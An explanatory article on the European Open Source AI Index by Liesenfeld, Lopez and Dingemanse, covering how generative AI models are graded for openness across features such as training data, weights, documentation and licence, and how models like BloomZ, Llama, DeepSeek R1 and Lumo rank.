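# The openness rankings of generative AI models by Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse

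## What "open" can mean for a language model, and how the project began

The European Open Source AI Index is a public ranking of generative AI models by how much of each model its maker has opened to outsiders. Andreas Liesenfeld, Alianda Lopez and Mark Dingemanse, three language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, started it in July 2023 as an online leaderboard, alongside a short paper, *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023). They examined 15 text generators that claimed to be open alternatives to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. All 15 were more open than ChatGPT, but many were trained on undocumented data, and few came with the data used to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Later editions cover far more models and show that most of the well-known "open" models are open only in their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which allow anyone with the hardware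 to run it.

### Open source in software

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it into the program that a computer runs. Software counts as open source when its source code is public under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the program. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that approves such licences, lists ten conditions in *The Open Source Definition* (2006). The code must be in the form a programmer would choose for making changes, so the output of a translator does not qualify. The licence may not exclude any person, group or line of business.

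A user could tell whether ordinary software was open by checking its code and licence. This was enough because the source code determines what the program does. For example, anyone who has the source of the Linux kernel, the core of a common operating system, can reliably rebuild the working program from it.

A language model does not fit this test. It is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, which are numbers that no programmer wrote and that a programmer cannot read or correct by hand. Training produces them by running code over an enormous body of text, which is why, according to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), software licences and the OSI's definition do not readily apply.

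People disagree about what counts as the "source" of a language model. Some say it is the training code, while others hold that the training data matters just as much (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld 2025). In October 2024, the OSI published a separate definition of open source AI. It requires the software used to prepare the data and train the model, the weights, and whatever training data the maker may legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI denies that training data is equivalent to source code, since people who modify a finished model do not necessarily go back to the data. It adds that requiring all the data would rule out open models in fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing. Critics reply that accepting anything less than all the data means giving up on reproducing the model.

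Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) warn in *Rethinking open source generative AI* that if the licence alone decides whether a model counts as open source, a company can put an approved licence on the weights, keep everything else secret and still claim that label.

### From training data to documentation

Training data comes first. For Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, the main stage of training used a mix of about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released that text and the data from every later stage with their paper, *Olmo 3*. Anyone with the data can search it for private, copyrighted or abusive content. Auditors who searched LAION, an open collection of images for training image generators, found pornography and harmful stereotypes. Outsiders can also check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training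 text. If nobody can check, a high score may reflect memorised answers, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list this among the problems with releasing only a model's weights in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Full release is rare, and in 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that even the makers of the most open models in their survey described their data instead of releasing it, sometimes because licences forbade release.

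The training code cleans the data and runs the training. The only code Meta shared for Llama 2 was the much shorter code that runs a finished model. An outsider can learn from the training code what the makers filtered out and in what order they trained the model on the rest. With both the code and the data, an outsider can in principle build a similar model, but few can afford to. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the largest Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million at market rates, for about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors. They also released smaller samples of the data for people with less money.

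Even a well-funded copy of a model would not match the original exactly, because computers round their sums and different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same recipe yields slightly different weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders therefore cannot verify that a published model came from its published data, which leaves room for undisclosed data or a hidden backdoor. They trained a small model of 1.6 billion weights with a fixed order for every operation, so anyone can replay a single step of its training on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit.

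This first training produces the base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. An outsider who has its weights can keep a fixed copy, train it further, look at its internal states, and see the probability it gives to any continuation. Michaelov and colleagues consider this access enough for testing and comparing models and for much of the research into how they work. But the weights do not include a record of what went into them. Donaghy and colleagues note that some biases in a model's preferences are very hard to detect until somebody happens to study the subject in question. A few makers also release checkpoints, copies of the weights from partway through training, which let researchers see when a behaviour first appears.

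Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. It needs its own data, including example conversations and often people's ratings of rival answers, which take expensive human work to produce. Meta tuned Llama 2 on more than a million human comparisons and did not release them. Teams without such data struggle to build assistants, and outsiders can't see which answers the raters preferred. Liesenfeld and colleagues trace some of the Falcon models' tuning data to Baize, a set of conversations that its makers generated by having ChatGPT talk to itself and released for research only. Falcon's maker nevertheless advertised the models for commercial use. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing this conflict if the tuning data had been secret.

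The end-user model is the tuned version that people talk to. Its weights allow everything that base weights allow, and a downloaded copy stays the same, whereas a hosted service can change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The provider of a hosted service may also add hidden instructions and filters, so a researcher cannot tell which part of the system produced an answer. Researchers who have the end-user weights still need the base model to separate the effects of tuning from those of the first training.

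Openness also involves documentation, including papers, model cards (short standard summaries of how a model works and how it performed in tests) and datasheets, which record how the makers collected and selected their data. These documents contain facts that the files themselves do not, such as how much energy training used. BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration, has a peer-reviewed estimate of its carbon footprint. None of the 15 systems in the 2023 survey had a peer-reviewed paper describing it.

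People ignore most of these distinctions in everyday usage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most models that people call open source are open-weight, meaning that the developer offers the weights for download but withholds the training code and data.

### Why the authors wanted openness

Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse's main example in 2023 was Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. Researchers had used it since 2021 through an interface that OpenAI offered as a free trial. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would switch the interface off. Liesenfeld and colleagues counted at least 100 research papers whose reproducibility this undercut, since nobody could rerun the experiments. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, found 96 preprints with "Codex" in the abstract and called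 that a likely undercount. After complaints, OpenAI offered to keep access open for researchers, but they had to apply, and access would last only for a limited, unspecified period.

Liesenfeld and colleagues saw two dangers in the episode. Science that relies on a company's product lasts only as long as the product does, and a free, convenient service makes its users dependent on one supplier. A growing gap in computing power between universities and a handful of firms makes this dependence worse.

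The Codex example alone, though, supports a narrower demand than the authors make. If OpenAI had released the weights, researchers could have kept a copy and repeated their experiments, even with the training data still secret. The case for opening the rest depends on auditing, which weights alone don't allow. The authors want outsiders to be able to find out whose writing a model learned from, whether its makers had the right to use it, and under what conditions people rated its answers. They mention datasets whose makers retracted them after critics examined the contents.

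They dismissed the usual argument for secrecy, that it keeps dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. Their paper calls safety a "pretext", and in Radboud University's *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise* Dingemanse declared ChatGPT "unfit for responsible use in research and teaching". Dismissing the safety argument is too quick, because releasing weights makes it easier for users to strip out safety controls, and a good training recipe is useful to malicious people as well. Elsewhere the authors grant that open data will not prevent careless use of a model, and in 2024 they accepted that some data, such as collections that may contain images of child abuse, needs to be assessed privately before anyone releases it.

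### From leaderboard to European index

Liesenfeld and colleagues presented the 2023 paper that July at a conference on conversational interfaces in Eindhoven. They kept adding models to the leaderboard, which soon held more than 50. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote the 2024 paper for a conference on fairness and accountability in Rio de Janeiro. It covers 40 text generators and 6 image generators. In light of the EU's new AI law, it also discusses open-washing, the practice of claiming credit for openness while withholding what would allow scrutiny.

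On 24 February 2025 the two relaunched the leaderboard as the European Open Source AI Index. They explained that few people enjoy looking at enormous tables, and that many only want to compare two models or find one for a classroom. The new site added search filters and guides. Its version of 27 August 2026 lists about 120 text and speech models.

The European Open Source AI Index is a non-profit resource hosted by Radboud's Centre of Language and Speech Technology. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse co-founded it, and its website lists Lopez among the small team of academics and community members who maintain it. A public grant from the Dutch Research Council to Dingemanse paid for both papers, and the website credits the council and Radboud's Centre for Language Studies for funding. In 2025 the council added a grant for teaching materials and tools for policy-makers, according to Radboud University's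 *How open is generative AI?*, which also reports that the UN, the UK House of Lords and Deutsche Bank have cited the work. *MusGO* (2025), by other researchers, adapts the method to AI systems that generate music.

### Composite and gradient

The project rests on the idea that openness is composite and gradient. It is composite because it consists of several parts, which a maker can open or close separately. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld compare it to press freedom, which a ranking of countries has to assemble from laws, politics and social conditions, and contrast it with temperature, which a single instrument can measure. It is gradient because each part, as well as the whole, can be open to different degrees. Meta, for instance, released the weights of Llama 2 only to people who had filled in a request form, so neither "open" nor "closed" describes them accurately.

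Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which both papers cite, had already placed AI systems on a six-level scale of openness. At the first level, nobody outside the developer can use the system. The second is staged release, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months. The next three are access through a website, access through a programming interface, and downloadable models. At the sixth, every component is public. Each step towards openness makes outside audits easier and misuse harder to control, which Solaiman treats as a trade-off for developers to weigh. Solaiman also sorted the components of a release by use, into the model itself, the material for analysing its risks, and the material for replicating it.

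Solaiman's scale gives each release a single position. The "downloadable" position includes both a model whose maker publishes only the weights and one whose maker withholds only some of the training data. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse graded each part of a release separately, so two such models get very different grades.

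## How a model is graded and scored

A feature is a part of a release that gets its own grade, such as the training code or the licence. An open grade earns one point, a partial grade half a point and a closed grade nothing, and the sum is the model's openness score. In the appendix to their 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse define 14 features in three areas: what the maker has released, how well the maker has documented it, and how people can access it.

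### The features

In the table, a preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly without waiting for peer review. A package is a bundle of software that users can install with a single command. An API (application programming interface) lets other programs send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. A responsible AI licence (RAIL) lets people use a model freely except for a list of harmful purposes.

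| Area | Feature | Open | Partial | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Code | All code for data processing and training | Some of it | None |
| | Base-model data | All datasets open to inspection | Some | None |
| | Base-model weights | Weights shared and training procedure fully open | One or both only in part | Neither |
| | Instruction-tuning data | All datasets open to inspection | Some | None |
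| | End-user weights | Full access | Limited access | No access |
| Documentation | Code documentation | Every component | Some components | None |
| | Architecture | Full account of the system and its training set-up | Partial account | None |
| | Preprint | Covers all parts of the system | Covers some parts | None |
| | Peer-reviewed paper | Covers data, training and tuning | Covers some parts | None |
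| | Model card | Comprehensive | Incomplete | None |
| | Datasheet | Comprehensive | Incomplete | None |
| Access | Package | Versioned package in a software repository | Code or web interface only | None |
| | API | Unrestricted | Commercial or restricted | None |
| | Licence | OSI-approved licence or RAIL for the whole system | For part of it | Unclear or other licence |

Image generators usually have no instruction tuning, so Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced the two tuning features with watermarking (hidden marks that identify a picture as synthetic) and request filtering. A maker that clearly states that its pictures carry no watermark earns the full point, because the grade measures disclosure, not whether the safeguard exists.

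The graders did not always follow the definitions strictly. According to the table above, base weights count as open only if the training procedure is open too. But on the last version of the original leaderboard, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, from the French company Mistral, was graded open for its base weights and closed for its code. The European index has since dropped the condition about training.

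### Changes to the list and the licence rule

Liesenfeld and colleagues graded 13 features in their 2023 paper. They did not yet grade model cards, and they counted the licence as documentation. Adding model cards brought the list to 14. The European Open Source AI Index still described 14 features in July 2025, though it had narrowed "architecture" to the hardware used for processing data and training. The index later dropped packages and APIs. Both were still in its *Llama 2* entry on 2 December 2025, but not in its entry for Mistral Large 3 on 9 April 2026. As of 27 August 2026, the index grades 12 features: five for availability, six for documentation, and the licence as the only access feature. Some of the site's older guides still refer to 14.

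The maintainers do not appear to have announced a reason. The music researchers surveyed for *MusGO* considered code, model weights and documentation more essential than packages or APIs. In July 2025 Dingemanse and Nityaa Kalra, who also works on the index, wrote that this fitted their own exploration of weighting the criteria differently for different fields. APIs are also awkward to grade because their availability changes. The 2024 grades listed an open API for BloomZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, but the European Open Source AI Index later listed the service as paused.

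The licence rule has changed twice. In 2023 a system was graded open only if a true open-source licence covered all of it, and partial if its licensing was less permissive or covered only some of it. In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also accepted responsible AI licences, which they considered more suitable than OSI-approved licences for anything above minimal risk. If a release had several licences, the most restrictive one decided the grade. Under the grading rules in *main-database*, the European Open Source AI Index's public data repository, only OSI-approved licences now count, and they must also cover the data sources and training code.

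The current rule makes it harder to earn credit by putting an approved licence on the weights alone. Mixtral's weights came under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence, which earned a full licence point in 2024 but would now earn half a point. The drawback is that a maker who opens everything but forbids harmful uses can no longer get full marks.

### Who is included, and on what evidence

The ranking covers models that their makers present as open. In 2023 Liesenfeld and colleagues left out systems as closed as ChatGPT, and products that merely passed users' requests on to it. The European Open Source AI Index includes any instruction-tuned model that its maker describes or markets as "open" or "open source", as well as models whose openness is only implied. Its maintainers find candidates through users' suggestions, chatbot leaderboards and the most-liked models on Hugging Face, a site for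 sharing models. They generally grade the latest version and largest size in each family, and acknowledge that this misses differences between sizes.

This rule makes sense for a project that checks claims, but the results do not describe AI models in general. A company that keeps its model secret and says so normally gets no grade, while one that releases the weights and calls the model open source may rank near the bottom.

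For the 2024 survey, graders relied only on what the makers had published, such as official documentation, preprints and code. The grades therefore measure disclosure, and an outsider's discovery that a maker had trained on undeclared data would not count as evidence. Each judgement comes with a link to the evidence and often an explanatory note.

Anyone can propose a grade. The European Open Source AI Index's *Contribution Guidelines* require contributors to cover every feature and link to their sources, and the maintainers may ask for changes before they accept a submission. In practice the team does most of this work itself. The database's activity records from 2025 list nine people who had raised issues, but they list only Dingemanse, Liesenfeld and their colleague Dick Blankvoort as submitting changes for review. Neither paper reports how often two people grading the same model separately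 would agree.

Review before publication evidently misses some mistakes. In April 2026, the *Mistral Large 3* entry in the European Open Source AI Index cited the page of MiniMax-M2.5, another company's model, as evidence for Mistral's model card. It is unclear whether the maintainers have since corrected the link. The error affects one of 12 features, and readers can still check the grade because the entry links to Mistral's own page elsewhere. A description published with the May 2025 data also has a stray "not" in its definition of open training data, which reverses the meaning. Such errors are easy to find because the evidence is public.

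### BloomZ and Llama 2

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrated the method on BloomZ and Meta's Llama 2, two models that their makers called open source. The grades below come from the last version of the original leaderboard.

| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 0 | BloomZ: code for training, tuning and running the model. Llama 2: code for running it only |
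| Base-model data | 1 | 0 | BloomZ: detailed documentation. Llama 2: "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Base-model weights | 1 | 0.5 | Llama 2: download only after a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | 1 | 0 | BloomZ: xP3, a public collection of prompts. Llama 2: undisclosed human comparisons |
| End-user weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | BloomZ: public download under a RAIL. Llama 2: consent form |
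| Code documentation | 1 | 0 | Llama 2: minimal examples only |
| Architecture | 1 | 0.5 | BloomZ: several papers and public recipes. Llama 2: a sketch in a company preprint |
| Preprint | 1 | 0.5 | Llama 2: much on training and safety, nothing on datasets |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 1 | 0 | BloomZ: papers on its tuning and its carbon footprint |
| Model card | 1 | 0.5 | Llama 2: very little detail |
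| Datasheet | 1 | 0 | BloomZ: a public description of xP3 |
| Package | 0 | 0 | None for either model |
| API | 1 | 0.5 | BloomZ: a public service. Llama 2: access after sign-up |
| Licence | 0.5 | 0 | BloomZ: Apache 2.0 for code, RAIL for weights. Llama 2: Meta's own licence |
| **Total out of 14** | **12** | **3** | |

Llama 2 did not earn a single full point. Its score consists of six half-points.

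Two of BloomZ's grades look too low. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that BigScience made the tuned weights openly available, yet the leaderboard grades them as partial. The licence is also graded partial, although their 2024 definition accepts both Apache 2.0 and a RAIL. In a later guide to the same comparison, Dingemanse (2024) notes that neither model is fully under an OSI-approved licence, which would justify the partial grade under the 2023 rule or the current one. With both grades raised, BloomZ would score 13. This would hardly affect the comparison with Llama 2, but it would have put BloomZ ahead of the leaderboard's top model, which had 12.5.

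Counting the two data features double raises the maximum to 16. BloomZ then gets 14 points, rising from 86% to 88% of the maximum, while Llama 2 stays at 3 and falls from 21% to 19%. Dropping packages and APIs instead, as the index has since done, would give the two models 11 and 2.5 points out of 12. The order of the two models does not depend on the weighting, because BloomZ scores at least as high on every feature.

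### Simpler ways to present the grades

A single score loses a lot of information. Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, also scored 3 on that leaderboard, but for different reasons. Its tuning data and end-user weights were open, while its base model was closed in every respect. Someone studying how companies tune their assistants would find Command R+ much more useful than Llama 2.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse discuss several ways to simplify further. One is to divide the scores into bands, like the EU's energy labels for household appliances. The bands could be equally wide, or a regulator could set the boundaries to suit some purpose. A single cutoff between open and closed is simpler still, and a law that grants exemptions to open models may need one. Any cutoff will separate models that hardly differ. With a cutoff at 7 points out of 14, for example, the chatbot Vicuna (7 points)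 would have counted as open and ChatRWKV (6.5) as closed.

The last option is to judge a model by a single feature. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider this the most reductive method and one of the most effective for open-washing. Almost half of the text generators in their survey looked open when judged by their weights alone, but only a handful did when judged by instruction tuning. Judging by licence can even reverse the order of two models. Mixtral, with 4 points and neither its training data nor its code released, had a better licence grade than BloomZ, with 12. One participant in the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* accepted that BloomZ's licence disqualified it as open source under the OSI's standard, but argued that access to data and training code mattered more than the licence on one component.

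### Problems with equal weights

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave every feature the same weight "for simplicity and transparency" and said that other choices were possible. Someone who needs to know what a model learned from could give the data features more weight. Since the grades are public and free to reuse, anyone can recalculate the ranking with different weights. The default weights still matter because most visitors won't do this.

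By default, documentation counts for much more than data. It made up six of the 14 features in 2024 and now makes up six of 12, whereas training data accounts for two. In principle, a complete preprint or peer-reviewed paper has to cover the data, so a maker with secret data should not get full marks for documentation. On the leaderboard, however, OpenChat 3.5, a Tsinghua University model built on Mistral's weights, had closed grades for both kinds of training data but open grades for its preprint and its peer-reviewed paper.

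OpenChat also shows how strengths elsewhere can make up for missing data. It scored 9.5, while Dolly, a model from the software company Databricks, scored 8.5 despite open grades for both kinds of data. If the data features counted double, Dolly would lead by 10.5 to 9.5. Heavier weights make this kind of compensation less likely, but ruling it out would take a minimum requirement, such as at least a partial grade for data before a model can reach the top band.

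Some features also overlap. A maker who withholds the training code usually loses the point for code documentation too, and the index's note on Mistral Large 3 reads "No code, so no documentation". On the old leaderboard, the same happened to all 13 models with a closed grade for code, not counting ChatGPT. Under the written rules, a maker can get credit for describing code it has not shared, but graders seem to give it rarely, if ever. The documentation feature is still useful for models with public code, since some of those are poorly documented.

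Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected companies to try to game any such score and to lobby for the easiest features to count most. They described their chart of the different methods as both "a manual for lobbyists" and a means to counter them. Their defence is to keep every grade and its evidence public, so that regulators can see what a proposed shortcut leaves out. This works against lobbying over how features are weighted, but does less against a company that collects points for preprints and model cards while keeping its data secret.

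Giving data more weight would not fully solve the problem either, because data is hard to grade well. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse called their assessment of it "relatively superficial". Makers were often vague about how they had processed their data. Many had merged and edited enormous collections in ways that outsiders could not retrace, and some models also learn from their users' conversations.

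The index's current standard for data disclosure is loose. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes four things a maker can disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, and the full dataset. A list of sources mainly helps people checking whether the maker had the right to use the material, the mixture helps those studying the model in theory, and the filtering method helps those trying to replicate it. Developers of other open models benefit most from the full dataset. The index accepts any one of the four as sufficient. A maker that lists only its sources can thus get the same data grade as the Allen Institute for AI, which released the full training text of Olmo 3, even though such a list gives auditors no text to search.

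Blankvoort acknowledges that a model with an "open data" grade may lack the details that a particular user needs. Many makers start from a model that somebody else has already tuned, so the datasets from every stage of tuning should be public, but makers often claim full openness while leaving some out. Even a public dataset with an open licence may contain copyrighted material that its compilers had no right to include. Blankvoort therefore advises anyone who relies on a model's open data to check independently that it is open enough for their purpose.

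## Which models rank high and low

### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

Liesenfeld and colleagues made their first ranking in June 2023, before Meta released Llama 2. They compared 15 projects, with ChatGPT as the closed reference. The most open were BigScience's BloomZ and its sister model mT0, followed by Open Assistant, a chatbot that volunteers built with the German non-profit LAION.

In the 2024 survey of 40 text generators, BloomZ was still near the top. AmberChat, from the research collaboration LLM360, and OLMo, an earlier model in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo family, were also near the top. Stable Diffusion was the most open of the six image generators. The scores below come from the last version of the original leaderboard, which also includes a few later models.

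| Model | Maker | Score out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Allen Institute for AI | 12.5 |
| BloomZ | BigScience | 12 |
| AmberChat | LLM360 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mistral | 4 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | Google | 3.5 |
| Orca 2 | Microsoft | 3.5 |
| Command R+ | Cohere | 3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.5 |

OLMo lost points only because it had no peer-reviewed paper and its API was only partly open. ChatGPT got its half-point for a preprint. No other model reached 10 points. The median score of the 45 models, excluding ChatGPT, was 5.5.

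The low scores of famous companies drew the most attention. In the *Nature* article *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open*, Gibney (2024) wrote that Meta and Microsoft were calling models open source while failing to disclose important information about them. But some famous companies' models scored at or above the median, including Microsoft's Phi 3, with 6, and Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, with 5.5.

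### The ranking in August 2026

The European Open Source AI Index of 27 August 2026, which was still current in late November, lists 123 models. The four ranked most open are YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University in Beijing; Apertus, from the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative; BloomZ; and Olmo 3. The three ranked least open are Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss internet company Proton.

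When YuLan-Mini joined the list, the European Open Source AI Index (2025) described it as fully open on nearly every measure and noted that its makers had published the base model's training data. BloomZ has been among the leaders for three years, even though far more models now compete with it. Most of the other makers near the top are research groups and non-profits. The companies among them, such as Hugging Face and the chipmaker AMD, do not earn most of their money by selling access to a chatbot.

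The exact order means little. In July 2025 an Olmo model was first, and in early July 2026 Apertus was fourth, two places lower than in August. Further down, the list contains long runs in reverse alphabetical order. One run of 12 models starts with XVERSE, TeleChat and Snowflake Arctic and ends with EXAONE and BitNet. That order is unlikely to be chance, so these models are probably tied, and a gap of ten places may reflect no difference in openness.

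Larger moves often happened because the maintainers replaced an old version of a model with a new one. In July 2025 the European Open Source AI Index listed 99 text and speech models. Alibaba's Qwen was just below the middle, with an entry that covered Qwen3 and listed its base model. In the August 2026 entry the base model is "unspecified", and Qwen is sixth from last. Poro, a Finnish model, was fourth in 2025, when it had its own base model. The newer version builds on Llama and is about 25th. Some of the movement must also come from the decision to stop grading packages and APIs, which took points away from models that were easy to use but poorly documented.

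The ranking measures openness, not ability. Kalra (2025) introduced a separate classification by performance: "latest" for a small set of top performers, "full" for other strong general-purpose models, and "limited" for small, specialised or outdated ones. These classes were out of date by August 2026, when the site still listed Llama 3.3, from December 2024, as "latest".

### The Llama family

Few companies have promoted a model as open source as prominently as Meta has promoted Llama. The European Open Source AI Index lists five versions separately (*Llama 2*, *Llama 3*, *Llama 3.1*, *Llama 3.3* and *Llama 4*), and all five rank in its bottom third.

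| Version | What Meta disclosed about training data | Weights | Papers and model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Base: "publicly available sources". Tuning: most of it withheld | Base and tuned, after an access request | Preprint with nothing on datasets; minimal model card |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Base: a vague description in a blog post. Tuning: nothing | Base and tuned, after an access request | No preprint; minimal model card |
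| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Base: "obtained from the web". Tuning: nothing, according to the entry | Base and tuned, after accepting the licence | Technical report; model card that omits the training process |
| Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | Base: "publicly available online data". Tuning: an assurance of quality | Tuned only, after accepting the licence | Preprint for the earlier Llama 3 models only; model card that omits the training process |
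| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Base: public and licensed data, and data from Meta's own services. Tuning: an assurance of quality | Base and tuned, after accepting the licence and giving personal details | No preprint; full model card |

Meta published code for running the models but not for training them, and it used its own "community licence" for all of them. The OSI has not approved any version of that licence.

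Of the five Llama models, Llama 4 and Llama 3.1 rank highest, followed by Llama 2, then Llama 3.3 and Llama 3. Small differences account for the gap of about 30 places between first and last. Llama 4 is the only one with a complete model card. Llama 3.1 has a long technical report, whereas Llama 3 has a blog post. Meta released no base model for Llama 3.3.

The gaps were just as small on the old leaderboard. Llama 2 scored 3, and Llama 3 scored 2.5 because it had no preprint. Llama 3.1 reached 4, mainly because it had a software package, which earned a full point then but would earn nothing now. Llama 3.1 also lost half a point because the graders marked its tuned weights as closed, probably by mistake, since Meta offered them on the same terms as the base weights.

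The *Llama 3.1* entry also understates what Meta disclosed about its training data. The technical report describes how Meta cleaned and filtered web text, and gives rough shares for general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages, but the entry states that the report contains nothing on the data for either stage of training. Under the standard Blankvoort described, an account of the filtering is enough, so Llama 3.1 could get some credit for its base data. Outsiders still cannot search the training text or see a list of its sources.

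Short statements about training data can matter a lot to the people whose writing is in it. Meta stated that the data for Llama 2's base model did not include data from its own products or services. For Llama 4, it listed public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. This is more informative than the description for Llama 3.3, "publicly available online data", but nobody outside Meta can check whether the data includes a particular post.

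Meta's licence is also less strict than it might seem. Dingemanse (2024) compared it with BloomZ's responsible AI licence, which forbids users to publish text from the model without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Meta's licence only forbids them to present the text as human-written. Someone who published unlabelled Llama articles would break BloomZ's rule but could plausibly claim to follow Meta's.

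### Models built on Llama

Other developers have tuned Llama's weights further and produced models that rank far higher. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu builds on the largest Llama 3.1 model and ranks about 33rd, more than 50 places above that model. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry, the institute released its tuning code with good documentation, described its sources of tuning data in a preprint, published a peer-reviewed paper and wrote a full model card.

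The Allen Institute for AI could not disclose the training data for Tülu's base model because nobody outside Meta has it. Tülu's entry calls the base model "irrevocably closed". Tülu also remains under Meta's licence, so the institute could not have earned a full licence grade.

OpenChat ranks even higher than Tülu. Its current version builds on the small Llama 3 model, though Llama 3 itself is seventh from last. An earlier version, built on Mistral's weights, scored well without any points for data. But Tülu's makers were more open about tuning data, so anyone studying how to turn a base model into an assistant will probably learn more from Tülu.

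Models built on Llama can rank above or below it. The last version of the original leaderboard had eight models that other developers had built on Llama 2. Llama 2 itself scored 3, and the eight ranged from 1 for Xwin-LM to 8 for an earlier Tülu. Xwin-LM scored below Llama 2 because its developers had added so little documentation. On the current list, Llama-Sherkala, which the Abu Dhabi company G42 built on Llama 3.1, also ranks far below its base model.

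This sensibly rewards developers for what they can control, but readers may easily misunderstand Tülu's rank, which reflects the openness of its second stage of training. Someone who wants to know whether private or copyrighted text went into the first stage can learn no more from Tülu than from Llama 3.1. For that purpose, a lower-ranked model with an open base may be the better choice, and the separate data grades are more useful than the total.

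### Differences within one company

Two of Meta's eight entries rank in the top 20: MobileLLM, a language model with fewer than a billion weights, and Omnilingual ASR, which turns speech into text. The other six, including the five Llama models, are in the bottom third. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper ranks about 20th, and its open-weight language model GPT OSS is near the middle, but the company keeps its main commercial models closed. Google's older research models T5 and BERT rank around 20th and 30th, more than 50 places above Gemma.

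One entry is not enough to call Meta or OpenAI an "open" or "closed" company. There does seem to be a pattern, in that their high-ranking models are small, old or specialised, and the company has less to lose if a competitor learns how to make them. A few entries cannot show that this is why the companies released them more openly, but a buyer should not expect a company's flagship model to be as open as its research releases.

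### DeepSeek R1

R1, the reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, is near the middle of the list. Anyone can download its base and tuned weights without filling in an access form like the one Meta requires for Llama. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) gave this and an easier-to-use API as main reasons why DeepSeek's models were slightly more open than Llama. The API no longer counts towards the ranking, but R1 still ranks above every Llama model.

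DeepSeek's technical reports describe the model's architecture in considerable detail but give much less information about its data. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry records only that the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text, and that tuning used about 1.5 million examples. R1's public repository contains no training code, and the model card omits risks, biases and limitations. Blankvoort and Dingemanse suspected that DeepSeek kept its data secret for commercial reasons, because its carefully filtered dataset seemed to be its main advantage and it could safely publish its training techniques as long as competitors lacked the data.

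They also objected that none of DeepSeek's reports had been peer reviewed. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025, but on 2 December 2025 the entry still read "No peer-reviewed paper found". Under the grading rules, a peer-reviewed paper that covers only part of a system earns a partial grade, so R1 probably deserved at least another half-point. Because many models have similar scores, that could have moved R1 up several places, even though its training data would have been no easier to inspect.

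### Lumo

Proton launched its assistant Lumo in July 2025 and advertised its code as "fully open source", so that anyone could verify that the assistant was private and secure. A comparison table on Proton's website also marked DeepSeek as open source. Dingemanse (2025) responded in late August that Lumo was the least open "open" assistant ever to enter the index, and that no part of it was open despite Proton's claim.

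The European Open Source AI Index's *Lumo AI* entry from the same day rates Lumo negatively on all 14 features then in use. Proton had disclosed no training data, weights, training code or model card. The graders could not tell which model Lumo ran on, though a trace in the web app's code pointed to Mistral 7B.

Proton replied on the social network Bluesky that "Lumo isn't a model; it uses open models", including the one that Dingemanse had praised as the most open. Its privacy policy listed OLMo 2, two Mistral models, and OpenHands, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Dingemanse answered on 1 September that the only open code was for the mobile and web apps. Proton had not published the hidden instructions that Lumo gives its models, or the method it uses to choose a model for each question, so users could not know which model had answered them. Dingemanse left the grades unchanged, but conceded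 that Lumo might not be a unified enough system to belong in the index. Lumo was still in the index a year later, in last place.

Proton's objection to the grading has some merit. Several features, such as base-model weights, make little sense for a service that passes questions to other people's models. Liesenfeld and colleagues had themselves left out products that only forwarded requests to ChatGPT. Readers also can't tell from a row of closed grades that the weights of the four named models are public.

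Dingemanse's argument that Lumo can be at most as open as the least open model it uses does not fit the rest of the ranking either. By that logic, Tülu could not rank above Llama 3.1, the model it is built on. The argument is more convincing when applied to privacy or auditing, where one undocumented component may prevent a check.

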